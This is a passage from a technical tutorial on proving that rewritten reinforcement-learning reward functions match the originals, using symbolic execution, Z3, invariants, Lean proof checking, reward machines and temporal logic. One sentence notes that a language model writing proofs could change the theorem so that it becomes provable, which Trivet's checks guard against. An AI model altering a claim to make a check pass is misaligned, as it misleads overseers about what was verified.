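|---|---|---|
| numpy or torch operations | the compiled code may need actual numbers, so the tool tries one value instead of all | move the arithmetic for one element into a plain Python function |
| simulator calls | the tool can't follow the call | read the values first and pass them in, or replace the call with a stub |
| random numbers | the same input can give different rewards | pass in the seed or the numbers drawn |
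| hidden state | the reward depends on earlier calls | pass in the old state and return the new one |
| clocks | the reward depends on when the code runs | pass in the time |

Most of these remedies amount to extracting a pure core, a function whose result depends only on its arguments and which changes nothing else. For example, this method has four of the five problems:

```python
def reward(self, sim):
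    dist = sim.distance_to_target()
    elapsed = int(time.time() - self.start)
    noise = random.choice([-1, 0, 1])
    bonus = 5 if elapsed < 60 else 0
    r = self.prev_dist - dist + bonus + noise
    self.prev_dist = dist
    return r
```

The first three lines of the body collect values from outside, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic that can move into a core:

```python
def core(dist: int, prev_dist: int, elapsed: int,
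         noise: int) -> tuple[int, int]:
    bonus = 5 if elapsed < 60 else 0
    return prev_dist - dist + bonus + noise, dist
```

The core also returns the distance to store for the next step, so CrossHair can find a mistake in that distance within a single call. CrossHair doesn't compare the method that collects the values, so that method should be short and identical in both versions. Extracting the core can itself introduce mistakes. If someone writes both cores from the same misreading of the original, the cores will agree even though both differ from the code in use.

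Seeding the random number generator makes runs repeatable, but the solver would have to work through the generator's code to relate the seed to the numbers. Passing in the numbers themselves, as `core` does with `noise`, is easier. If one version might draw more numbers than the other, each should also return how many it used.

Some calls are too deep in the code to move, but a stub can replace such a call and return a made-up result. The comparison then covers only the values the stub can return, such as a single distance if the stub always returns 7. If the stub returns a symbol that can be any integer, the comparison covers every distance the simulator can produce, but also negative ones that it may never produce. Granberry and colleagues limited each symbol to values that the real database would allow.

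Such a limit is an assumption, so it belongs in the written precondition. It's safer to start with a wide limit, because one too narrow can hide a real difference. But a wide limit produces false counterexamples, which take time to sort out. CrossHair found apparent violations in 2,113 of Granberry and colleagues' functions, but after review the researchers judged only 241 of these to be real bugs.

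A stub also has to give both versions the same answers. Suppose the original calls `distance()` once and stores the result, while the rewrite calls it twice. If the stub can return 3 and then 8 within the same step, the solver may find a difference that can't occur in a simulator whose state doesn't change between the calls. CrossHair's *Changelog* notes that since version 0.0.96, symbolic functions, which stand in for functions passed as arguments, can return different values on repeated calls. This suits a clock or a random generator, but not a distance that stays fixed during a step.

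Comparing the original with an identical copy is a good first test of the setup. Ramos and Engler did this with 622 C functions, and UC-KLEE reported differences in 12 of them. Such checks exposed bugs and unintended randomness in UC-KLEE. If CrossHair finds a difference between a reward function and its copy, the function probably still depends on a clock, a random number or some stored value. Recent versions of CrossHair also print a notice and exit with status 2 when they detect such behaviour, so an automated pipeline should treat that status as a failed check.

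## Loops and trajectories: bounded checks and proofs for every length

A reward function that scores a whole trajectory usually contains a loop that runs once per step. The Z3 queries so far were for code without loops, and symbolic execution of a loop can produce infinitely many paths. A bounded check avoids this by comparing the two versions only on trajectories up to a chosen length. A proof by induction covers every length, but it needs a fact that connects the two loops.

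### Unrolling a loop

Unrolling a loop k times means replacing it with k copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop would have got that far. The result has no loop, so a solver can compare it like any other loop-free code. Suppose that the original subtracts 1 for every violation in a trajectory, and that a rewrite stops counting at 8:

```python
def original(violations):
    r = 0
    for v in violations:
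        if v:
            r = r - 1
    return r

def capped_rewrite(violations):
    count = 0
    for v in violations:
        if v and count < 8:
            count = count + 1
    return -count
```

The following code unrolls both loops k times. The Python loop only builds the formula, which itself contains no loop.

```python
from z3 import Bool, Int, IntVal, If, And, Solver

def compare_up_to(k):
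    n = Int("n")                            # length of the trajectory
    v = [Bool(f"v{i}") for i in range(k)]   # violation at each step
    r, count = IntVal(0), IntVal(0)
    for i in range(k):                      # k copies of both bodies
        hit = And(n > i, v[i])
        r = If(hit, r - 1, r)
        count = If(And(hit, count < 8), count + 1, count)
    s = Solver()
    s.add(n >= 0, n <= k)                   # exclude longer runs
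    s.add(r != -count)
    return s.check()

print(compare_up_to(8))   # unsat
print(compare_up_to(9))   # sat
```

The first answer covers all 511 trajectories of at most eight steps, and the two versions agree on all of them. At length 9, the solver finds the trajectory with nine violations, for which the original returns −9 and the rewrite returns −8.

The condition `n <= k` excludes runs that need more than k copies of the loop body. This matters most when the two loops advance at different speeds. Suppose another rewrite handles two steps per iteration. With four copies of each body, the original covers four steps and the rewrite covers eight. Without the condition, the truncated original would return −4 on a trajectory with six violations and the rewrite would return −6, which is a false counterexample. Alive2, the LLVM validator, prevents this by sending every run that needs another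 copy to a special block and adding a precondition that neither version reaches that block. It therefore compares only runs that finish within the bound in both versions.

### Choosing a bound

Lopes and colleagues recommend at least two copies even for optimizations that don't change loops, because the first copy starts from the initial values and only the second starts from values set by an earlier iteration. For example, a reward for progress might add `prev - dist` at each step and then set `prev = dist`. A rewrite that omits the update to `prev` is correct for the first step and wrong from the second step on.

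Checking optimizations that do change loops may require as many as 64 copies of the loop body. Vectorization, which processes several entries at once, can merge 32 iterations of the source into one iteration of the target, so the source needs 64 copies to cover two iterations of the target. The same applies when someone replaces a loop over steps with tensor operations on blocks of 32 steps.

A larger bound isn't always better. When Lopes and colleagues raised the number of copies for LLVM's unit tests, the running time grew roughly linearly, and Alive2 proved fewer tests correct because more comparisons ran out of time or memory.

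Making the constants in the code smaller can help instead. After Alive2 missed seven of the 36 known bugs mentioned earlier, the researchers edited those tests by hand, for instance by reducing the number of iterations, and Alive2 then found all but one. If the cap in the example were 1,000 instead of 8, a check would need 1,001 copies to expose the mistake, but lowering the cap to 3 would expose it with four. This is only a way to look for differences, because `unsat` for the edited code proves nothing about the code in use.

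### When a bounded check is a full proof

A bounded check is a full proof if no run can exceed the bound. Proving this takes one more query, which checks whether any input satisfies the precondition and still needs another iteration after k copies of the loop body. If the result is `unsat`, k copies are enough.

A loop that repeats `dist = dist - speed` while `dist > 0` has no explicit limit on its number of iterations. But if `dist` starts as an integer of at most 100 and `speed` is an integer of at least 1, the solver can prove that the loop runs at most 100 times.

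For trajectories, the limit usually comes from the environment. If the simulator ends every episode after 200 steps, 200 copies give a full proof. If it ends every episode after 8 steps, even the capped rewrite is equivalent to the original. The episode length is then part of the precondition, and an assertion such as `assert len(violations) <= 200` makes it explicit. For some finite-state rewards, a program can compute a sufficient bound from the code, but this isn't possible for most loops.

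### Why no tool can decide every pair

Program equivalence is undecidable. Suppose the original returns 0 for every trajectory, and the rewrite simulates some program P for as many steps as the trajectory is long, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 otherwise. Both functions always return a number, and they are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether two programs are equivalent could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and which no algorithm can solve.

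For any fixed length, the same pair is easy to compare by running the simulation. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, define six notions of equivalence and note that only one is decidable. The decidable one is agreement on all runs in which loops iterate at most k times and recursion goes at most k levels deep, provided each variable has finitely many possible values.

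Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all pairs, but it may still be possible to prove a particular pair equivalent. If two versions differ and both always return, checking longer and longer trajectories will eventually reveal the difference. Algorithms also exist for restricted kinds of programs. For example, Lopes and Monteiro's *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs* proposes one for programs that combine integer arithmetic with uninterpreted functions.

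Refactoring makes equivalence easier to prove because the two versions tend to be similar. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, argue that comparing successive versions can be easier than proving that one version is correct, because nobody has to specify what the program should do and the problem splits naturally into smaller parts. They report that an automatic invariant is enough to prove the equivalence of loops and recursive functions in most practical cases.

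### An equation that links two loops

An invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every iteration. A relational invariant is one about the variables of two programs at once, like Necula's equation g·i + 3 = r. Take an original that adds up progress minus penalty at each step, and a rewrite that keeps separate sums:

```python
def original(a, b):
    r = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
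        r = r + (a[i] - b[i])
    return r

def rewrite(a, b):
    p = q = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
        p = p + a[i]
        q = q + b[i]
    return p - q
```

The relational invariant is r = p − q. At the start all three variables are 0, and 0 = 0 − 0. If the equation holds before an iteration, then afterwards

r + (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (p − q) + (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (p + aᵢ) − (q + bᵢ),

so it still holds. Both loops run `len(a)` times, so the equation also holds at the end, where the original returns r and the rewrite returns p − q. This proves that the functions agree for integer lists of every length, as long as `b` has an entry for each step.

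The solver has to check only one iteration, starting from any values that satisfy the invariant:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver

r, p, q, a_i, b_i = Ints("r p q a_i b_i")
s = Solver()
s.add(r == p - q)                              # true before
s.add(r + (a_i - b_i) != (p + a_i) - (q + b_i))  # false after
print(s.check())   # unsat
```

If both versions add up per-step rewards in the same order, the invariant is that the two running totals are equal. The step query is then the earlier comparison of two loop-free reward functions, so the proof for the running example's corrected rewrite also covers sums over trajectories of any length.

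When the step query returns `sat`, the versions may still be equivalent. Suppose a rewrite of the violation counter subtracts 1 only if `v and r <= 0`. The extra condition makes no difference, since r starts at 0 and never increases. But with the invariant "both totals are equal", the solver can start from a total of 5. From there, a violation takes the original to 4 and leaves the rewrite at 5. No trajectory reaches that starting state. Adding "and the total is at most 0" to the invariant excludes it, and the proof succeeds.

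For the capped rewrite, the invariant r = −`count` genuinely fails at `count` = 8. The step query can't distinguish a genuine failure from a spurious one. A bounded check can help, because any counterexample it finds comes from an actual trajectory.

### Lining up the iterations

The invariant can be easier or harder to find, depending on which iterations the proof compares. *Relational Verification using Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives two functions that find the largest number in a list, such as the highest speed in a trajectory. One starts with the first entry as its maximum and loops from the second. The other loops from the first entry and handles it as a special case inside the loop.

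If a proof pairs the first iterations of the two loops, one function is always an entry ahead, so the two maxima can differ while the loops run. The invariant then has to be that each maximum is the largest entry its function has read so far. Such claims about every entry are hard for a solver. If the proof instead runs the second function's first iteration separately, both loops continue from the second entry, and the invariant is just that the positions match and the maxima match.

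Chen and colleagues' tool, Coeus, searches for a good way to combine the two programs. It has a library of 37 proof rules and tactics, and reinforcement learning trains it to try the most promising first. A poor choice wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because a separate verifier must prove the resulting conditions. Coeus verified 88% of 259 problems, while the existing verifiers in the comparison solved fewer than half. The problems included compiler transformations and pairs of programs written by different people.

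### Regression verification

Godlin and Strichman's method avoids the search for an invariant by always using the same assumption, which is that matching calls return equal results. Their rule applies to recursive functions, so a loop first has to become a function that runs the body once and then calls itself for the remaining steps. The method then has three steps:

1. Match each function in the original with one in the rewrite that takes the same kinds of arguments. If a function has no match, copy its body into the functions that call it.
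2. In each matched pair, replace calls to matching functions with calls to the same uninterpreted function.
3. Check that the two bodies, which now contain no loops or recursion, return equal results for equal inputs.

If the check succeeds for every pair, all the matched functions return equal results whenever both finish.

Godlin and Strichman illustrate the rule with two functions that compute the greatest common divisor. The first returns a if b = 0 and otherwise calls itself with b and a mod b. The second makes the same call if b > 0 and otherwise returns a. In Z3, with H in place of the recursive calls, the check is:

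```python
from z3 import Ints, Function, IntSort, If, Solver

a, b = Ints("a b")
H = Function("H", IntSort(), IntSort(), IntSort())

body_1 = If(b == 0, a, H(b, a % b))
body_2 = If(b > 0, H(b, a % b), a)

s = Solver()
s.add(a >= 0, b >= 0)
s.add(body_1 != body_2)
print(s.check())   # unsat
```

The solver needs no facts about divisors. The argument is an induction on the depth of recursion, so it isn't circular to assume that the recursive calls agree. For calls that make no further calls, the check alone proves agreement. If all calls up to some depth agree, replacing them with H is justified, so the check proves agreement one level deeper. If there is a precondition, the recursive calls must satisfy it too. They do here, because b and a mod b are never negative.

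### What the rule assumes about termination

The induction works only for runs that end. Suppose the original returns 0, and the rewrite calls itself with the same argument, ignores the result and then returns 0. Once the recursive call is replaced, both bodies return 0, so the check succeeds even though the rewrite never finishes.

A second rule closes this gap. It requires that the functions satisfy the first rule and that both versions make each matching call under the same conditions and with the same arguments. The two divisor functions meet these requirements, because b ≠ 0 and b > 0 are equivalent for non-negative b, and both calls receive b and a mod b. The rewrite with the unnecessary call to itself does not, because the original makes no such call. Together, the rules prove that for every input either both versions return the same value or neither finishes.

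Without the second rule, results also don't carry over from one rewrite to the next. A version that never finishes agrees, in this weak sense, with every other version. If it came between two working versions in a series of rewrites, both comparisons would succeed even if the working versions gave different rewards. Termination is rarely in doubt for a `for` loop over a recorded trajectory, but it is worth checking for a `while` loop.

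Godlin and Strichman's third rule covers programs that may run forever, such as a service that emits a reward after every step. It requires matching functions to return the same values, read the same number of inputs, and make the same calls and outputs in the same order.

### Equivalent functions that the rule can't prove

The method can fail for equivalent programs. Godlin and Strichman give two functions that add the numbers from 1 to n, here in Python:

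```python
def one_at_a_time(n):
    return n if n <= 1 else n + one_at_a_time(n - 1)

def two_at_a_time(n):
    return n if n <= 1 else n + (n - 1) + two_at_a_time(n - 2)
```

The two functions agree for every natural number n. But once H replaces their recursive calls, the first returns n + H(n − 1) and the second returns n + (n − 1) + H(n − 2). No constraint relates H(n − 1) to H(n − 2), so for n = 2 the solver can set both H(1) and H(0) to 0, which gives results of 2 and 3. An induction that matches two calls of the first function with one call of the second proves the functions equal.

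In another of their examples, one version adds n to the result of the recursive call, and the other adds it only if that result is not negative. The result is never negative, but H can return a negative number, so the check fails. The condition `r <= 0` above had the same problem, and the remedy is again to add a fact about the values that can occur.

The rule generally works for changes that stay within one function and don't move code between iterations, such as reversing a condition, replacing nested conditions with early returns, or turning recursion into a loop. With inlining, it also covers extracting code into a new function. It doesn't cover splitting one loop into two, which is a natural way to tidy a reward function. For example, the original loop might compute r, the sum of aᵢ − bᵢ, while the rewrite uses one loop to add up progress, p, and another to add up penalties, q. The two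 versions can still be proved equivalent by merging the new loops and then using the invariant r = p − q. Merging is safe because the two loops don't share any variables that they change.

### Proofs that a model writes and a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are programs for writing proofs, which a small component called the kernel checks step by step. They support induction, so they can handle loops of any length. Writing the proofs by hand takes so much effort that few people would do it for a refactoring. Language models now write some of them, and users don't have to trust the model because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

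*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* presents Trivet, which works on the same kind of function pairs as Alive2. A conventional program first writes the theorem and an outline of the proof in Lean. It handles routine cases, such as those where the source has undefined behaviour, and leaves gaps for the rest. A language model fills the gaps, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts. In parallel, the model proposes counterexamples, which Trivet turns into proofs that the target does not refine the source.

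Trivet accepts a refinement proof only if the kernel accepts it, it contains no placeholders for missing steps, it uses only Lean's standard axioms, and the two functions and the theorem are unchanged. The last condition is important when a model writes the proof, since changing the claim is the easiest way to make it provable.

Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Of the 148 transformations, 28 had loops, all from a restricted class, and the one unresolved case was among them. The outline reduced the average cost of a proof by 88% on cases that the model could also solve without it, and led to 26 additional proofs.

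Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, check programs that language models have translated from C to Rust. No formal semantics describes both languages in the same terms, so their tool, R2C2, compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate language and compares the results. The two versions can store the same data differently. A C array may be a pointer to its first element, while its Rust counterpart is a structure with a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract list. Much of the proof is the same for all programs, so the researchers proved that part in advance, and AI agents write only what is specific to each program.

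R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct for runs of any length. It found counterexamples for three, which two earlier tools had both missed, and reached no verdict on the other 30. A check took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. That is far slower than a query for a loop-free reward function, but it costs much less than a training run with the wrong reward. A shared abstract list would also suit a port from numpy to torch, where the two versions store the same numbers in different objects.

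Some such proofs can be generated without a language model. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents REM2.0, which moves a selected piece of Rust code into a new function and can then generate a Coq proof that the behaviour is unchanged. Two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the original and refactored code into a form that can be used in Coq proofs. On 20 verification benchmarks, REM2.0 constructed complete proofs for the cases within the subset of Rust that these tools support. The proofs are optional because they take much longer than the extraction, which takes only a few milliseconds.

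This kind of refactoring could isolate a reward function's pure core, but REM2.0 works only for Rust, and the other two tools work on LLVM code. For a Python reward function, someone would first have to translate both versions into Lean or Rocq, which carries the same risk of mistakes as translating them into Z3 by hand.

### Whether a proof survives the next refactoring

Teams that prove something about their reward code will want the proof to still work when the code changes again. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often an existing proof still works after a refactoring that preserves behaviour. They started with small Lean programs, each with a specification and a proof that the program meets it. They refactored the programs automatically, proved in Lean that each new version equals the old one, and then ran the old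 proof unchanged on the new version.

Their benchmark, RefactorProof, contains 458 refactored versions of 185 programs. The table gives the average share of versions on which the old proof still worked, for proofs written by people and for proofs by three models specialized in theorem proving:

| Refactoring | Human proofs | Model proofs |
|---|---|---|
| store the result in a temporary variable first | 100% | 100% |
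| reverse a condition and swap its branches | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
| swap the operands of an operation such as + | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20–25% |
| move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10–25% |

Most of the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. Once the function's body has moved into a helper, that definition is only a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof no longer applies. The human and model proofs in the table cover different programs. On the programs that both had proved, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often. However, these programs were short and had no recursion, and with five attempts each, the models had proved only 14–16% of all programs.

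For the two refactorings that move code into a helper, changing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 broken human proofs and 58 of the 85 broken model proofs that were eligible for this repair. A broken proof is therefore weak evidence that the code's behaviour has changed.

Often no repair is necessary. Suppose a team has proved that the original reward function returns a negative number after every collision. If it then proves that the rewrite always returns the same number as the original, the rewrite has this property too. Mandiga and Li left their equivalence proofs out of the test to see whether the old proofs would work without them.

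Loops make equivalence harder to prove. An automatic search in Lean proved equivalence for 408 of 410 candidates across four of the five refactorings, but for only 50 of 122 in the fifth, swapped operands. Nearly all of the failures with swapped operands were recursive programs. Their proofs often need induction, which the search didn't attempt.

An equivalence proof also needs maintenance, because the next refactoring changes one of its two functions. If the repository keeps an unchanged copy of the original, only one side of the comparison changes. Engineers can also compare a new rewrite with the last version that passed, which is usually more similar and so easier to match. Exact equality, unlike agreement within a tolerance, carries over from version to version as long as every proof uses the same precondition and the functions always terminate.

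## Reward machines and temporal-logic tasks: where equivalence is decidable

Proving that two loops agree on inputs of every length requires an invariant, and no algorithm can find one for every pair of programs. But some reward code stores only a limited amount of information about the past, such as whether a robot has already fetched coffee. For this code, an algorithm can always find either an invariant that proves the loops agree or a counterexample.

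### Comparing two reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads event labels and emits a reward at each step. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four main parts:

- a finite set V of states, one of which is the initial state
- a finite set P of events, where a label is the set of events that occur in one step, so k events give 2ᵏ labels
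- a transition function δ(v, ℓ), which gives the state that follows state v after label ℓ
- an output function σ(v, ℓ), which gives the reward for reading ℓ in state v

A separate labelling function computes each label from the environment's state, action and next state. Two machines A₁ and A₂ are equivalent if A₁(λ) = A₂(λ) for every label sequence λ, where A(λ) is the sequence of rewards that machine A emits for λ.

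Reward code that stores something between steps is a reward machine if the stored value has finitely many possibilities and the reward depends only on that value and the events. Take the task "fetch coffee, then reach the office", with event c for coffee and event o for the office. The original stores one of three values. The rewrite stores one of four, because it also remembers a visit to the office without coffee:

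```python
def original(state, c, o):
    if state == "no coffee" and c:
        return "coffee", 0
    if state == "coffee" and o:
        return "done", 1
    return state, 0

def rewrite(state, c, o):
    if state in ("nothing", "office only"):
        if c and o:
            return "done", 1
        if c:
            return "coffee", 0
        if o:
            return "office only", 0
    if state == "coffee" and o:
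        return "done", 1
    return state, 0
```

The earlier advice for stored values was to treat them as extra outputs and require them to be equal. That fails here because the two versions store different values. Instead, an algorithm can work out which values belong together:

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. For each label, compare the rewards that the two machines emit from the current pair. If they differ, stop and return the labels that led there.
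3. Otherwise, add the next pair of states to the list, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat for every pair on the list. If no new pair remains, the machines are equivalent.

```python
from collections import deque

def compare(labels):
    start = ("no coffee", "nothing")
    seen = {start}
    queue = deque([(start, [])])
    while queue:
        (u, w), path = queue.popleft()
        for c, o in labels:
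            u_next, r_1 = original(u, c, o)
            w_next, r_2 = rewrite(w, c, o)
            if r_1 != r_2:
                return path + [(c, o)]      # counterexample
            pair = (u_next, w_next)
            if pair not in seen:
                seen.add(pair)
                queue.append((pair, path + [(c, o)]))
    return None                             # equivalent

separate = [(False, False), (True, False), (False, True)]
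print(compare(separate + [(True, True)]))   # [(True, True)]
print(compare(separate))                    # None
```

With 3 and 4 states there are at most 12 state pairs, and with 4 labels at most 48 comparisons. The first call stops at the fourth comparison because a single label, in which both events occur, is enough to separate the two versions. If that label comes in the first step, the rewrite gives the reward at once, while the original records the coffee and gives no reward until a later visit to the office.

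The second call leaves out the label with both events, and the search ends after four pairs. This table gives the rewards from the original and the rewrite for each of them:

| original / rewrite | neither event | c | o | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee / nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| no coffee / office only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| coffee / coffee | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
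| done / done | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the two events never coincide, only the first three columns of rewards matter, and the versions agree on sequences of any length. The proof is by induction, as it is for loops. The two versions start in a listed pair, and from any listed pair, every label that can occur leads to a listed pair and gives the same reward in both versions. The list serves as the relational invariant, so there is no need to guess one.

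The rewrite's extra state doesn't change the rewards, since "nothing" and "office only" lead to the same rewards whatever happens next. Xu and colleagues call two states equivalent if the machines emit the same rewards from them for every label sequence. They prove that an agent's optimal action values are then the same in both states. Once a team has proved equivalence over all labels, it could therefore copy the values an agent has learned under the original to the matching states of the rewrite instead of retraining from scratch.

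A finite number of states also limits how long the shortest counterexample can be. We can group the two machines' seven states by the rewards they lead to over one label, then over two labels, and so on. If an extra label doesn't split any group, longer sequences won't either. Seven states can form at most seven groups, so six labels are enough to reveal any difference. Running both versions on all 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six labels would therefore prove full equivalence, although exploring pairs takes much less computation.

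Twenty events give over a million labels, which can be too many to check one by one. A solver can then replace the inner loop over labels. For each pair of states, it uses one query to search for a label that gives different rewards, and further queries to find the pairs that can follow. Solvers also help with the more general machines in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024), which emit a reward function at each step instead of a number. Comparing two such outputs means comparing two loop-free reward functions.

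### Labels that the environment can produce

Whether c and o can coincide depends on the building. Suppose it has four rooms in a row: a coffee room, a hall, a corridor and an office. The robot starts in the hall, and at each step it stays put or moves to a neighbouring room. Event c occurs when a step ends in the coffee room, and o when it ends in the office. No step produces both, so the two versions always give the same reward. If the office has a coffee machine too, the robot can walk through the corridor into the office and trigger both events at once. The original then gives 0 and the rewrite gives 1.

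Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if it belongs to a trajectory in which every transition has a probability above zero. Several reward machines can encode the same reward function for an environment, since they only have to agree on attainable sequences. In one of their experiments, an algorithm learned a reward machine for a car that must obey right-of-way rules. The learned machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable label sequences. Restricting a refactoring's equivalence claim to attainable sequences adds a precondition about which transitions are possible in the environment.

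The same search can check this weaker claim if it explores triples of an environment state and one state from each reward machine, following only transitions that the environment allows. The example has at most 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 triples. In the building with one coffee machine, the search reaches 12 of them and finds no difference. With the second coffee machine in the office, it finds the two-step counterexample.

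If two machines differ on some attainable sequence, Xu and colleagues prove that they also differ on one whose length is at most

2^|M| (|A₁| + |A₂| + 2) − 1,

where |M| is the number of environment states, and |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of machine states. For the example, this is 16 × 9 − 1 = 143. The factor of 16 arises because the proof tracks the set of rooms in which the robot could be, given the labels so far, and four rooms have 16 subsets. The proof also adds a state to each machine for "wrong reward". This produces two automata with 16 × 4 = 64 and 16 × 5 = 80 states, and a sequence that separates them needs at most 64 + 80 − 1 = 143 labels.

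Counting triples gives a smaller bound here. A counterexample needs only one route through the building, so the search can track a single room instead of a set of rooms. The shortest route to a mismatch never visits the same triple twice, so it takes at most 48 steps. With 20 rooms, counting triples would give a limit of 240 steps, while the formula would give about 9.4 million. The formula gives the smaller bound only when the environment is tiny and the machines are large. For a one-state environment and two machines with 10 states each, it gives 43, while counting triples gives 100.

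Xu and colleagues' bound gives a training episode length that is guaranteed to be enough to reveal every mistake in a learned machine. For their office world, a grid of 9 × 12 cells, that length is more than 10³² steps. They used episodes of 1,000 steps, and the agent still learned optimal policies.

A physics simulator has too many states to list. It is easier to state a rule about the labels, such as "c and o never occur together", and compare the machines only on labels that follow it, as the second call to `compare` does. An assertion in the labelling function can stop the run if the rule fails.

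### Rewards that move to another step

Exploring pairs compares rewards step by step, so it rejects the earlier parcel rewrite, which gives the reward one step late and multiplies it by 1/0.99. For reward machines, it is possible to decide equality of returns as well. The search first collects all reachable pairs without stopping at a mismatch. It then looks for a number D for each pair, with D = 0 for the initial pair, such that for every pair and every label

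D(pair) = r₁ − r₂ + γD(next pair),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the original and the rewrite. D is the difference between the two returns from that pair onwards. These are linear equations with one unknown per pair, so a solver can always decide whether they have a solution. They have one exactly when the returns are equal for every infinite label sequence. If episodes can end, D must also be 0 at the end.

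In the parcel example, the rewrite still has to give 1/0.99 after the pickup, so D is −1/0.99 there. At the pickup, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.99 × (−1/0.99) = 0, as required. D is the potential Φ from Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but here it comes from the equations, so an engineer doesn't have to supply it.

Research on learning reward machines from preferences uses an even looser standard. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) calls two machines order-respecting equivalent if they rank the outputs for any two label sequences the same way. This isn't enough for a refactoring. Suppose a machine emits 0, 1 or 2, and the rewrite changes every 2 to 10. The ranking stays the same, but three rewards of 1 used to total more than a single 2 and now total less than a single 10.

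Hsiung and colleagues also note that an exact comparison may be infeasible if the two sides have no common representation. Their algorithm can then compare the machines on sampled sequences, which shows only that they are probably approximately equal.

### Tasks written in temporal logic

A formula can describe a task more briefly than a machine can. Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time:

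| Formula | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |

*Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (Raskin and Tsai, 2024) uses LTL formulas for hard constraints, which a system must always meet, and a reward machine for softer goals. An LTL formula can therefore act as a constraint function for a whole trajectory.

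Two formulas are equivalent if neither can be true without the other. Checking this takes one search in each direction, as with constraint functions for single steps. A trace is the sequence of labels from a run, and in standard LTL it never ends, so a program can't check equivalence by trying out traces. Instead, it translates the formula "original and not rewrite" into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines a version that accepts a trace if some run of the automaton on it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

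Since the automaton is finite, it accepts some trace exactly when a path from the initial state leads to a cycle that contains an accepting transition. The program searches for such a cycle. If it finds one, following the path and then repeating the cycle forever gives a counterexample. If it finds none in either direction, the formulas are equivalent. Deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory in the length of the formulas, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. Formulas for a single task are often short enough that the running time isn't a problem.

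In the coffee task, F(c and F o) requires coffee and then the office. Simplifying it to (F c and F o), as if multiplying out a bracket, drops the required order. If the robot visits the office first, then gets coffee and never returns to the office, the second formula is true and the first is false. Every trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so the rewrite only loosens the task.

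F includes the present step as well as later ones, so F(c and F o) is true even when both events happen in the same step, as in the rewritten reward machine. The original machine corresponds to F(c and X F o), which requires the office visit to come at least one step later.

### Traces that end

Training episodes usually end, and this changes which formulas are equivalent. On an infinite trace, "not X p" and "X not p" mean the same thing, because there is always a next step and p is either true or false there. At the last step of a finite trace there is no next step, so "X p" and "X not p" are both false, which makes "not X p" true.

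Suppose a constraint requires that whenever a car sees a red light, it is not moving at the next step. If the formula uses "X not moving", every episode that ends on a red light violates the constraint. If a rewrite uses "not X moving" instead, ending on a red light does not violate the constraint, though an earlier step still could.

Two formulas can also be equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, point out that on finite traces, G F p and F G p both mean that p is true at the end. On infinite traces, G F p means that p is true infinitely often, while F G p means that p is always true from some step on. If p alternates between true and false forever, only G F p holds. A tool for infinite traces can therefore reject a rewrite that leaves the reward for finite episodes unchanged,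 as well as approve one that changes it.

Finite traces make the check simpler because an ordinary finite automaton is enough to determine whether a formula holds. The pair search can run directly on two such automata, comparing "accept" and "reject" instead of rewards.

Alur and colleagues study a version of LTL that gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ, so a robot that reaches its goal after n steps gets λⁿ. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v. Some familiar equivalences fail even on infinite traces. With λ = 0.9, "X not p" is worth 0.9 if p is false at the next step and 0 if p is true, while "not X p" is worth 1 if p is false and 0.1 if p is true. Alur and colleagues prove that if all operators share one discount factor, there is a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. It should then be possible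 to compare two such formulas using the equations for D.

### A checker for hardware assertions

Chip designers write similar formulas, called SystemVerilog assertions, to specify how signals must behave from one clock cycle to the next. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) built an open checker that tests whether two assertions are equivalent. Its results are part of the training signal for a language model that translates English into assertions.

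The checker runs a bounded model checker twice, with Z3 as the solver. The first run assumes that the reference assertion holds and searches for a violation of the model's candidate, and the second run swaps the two. With the reference as the original and the candidate as the rewrite, the results mean:

| Assume original, check rewrite | Assume rewrite, check original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | equivalent |
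| pass | fail | the rewrite is weaker and permits more |
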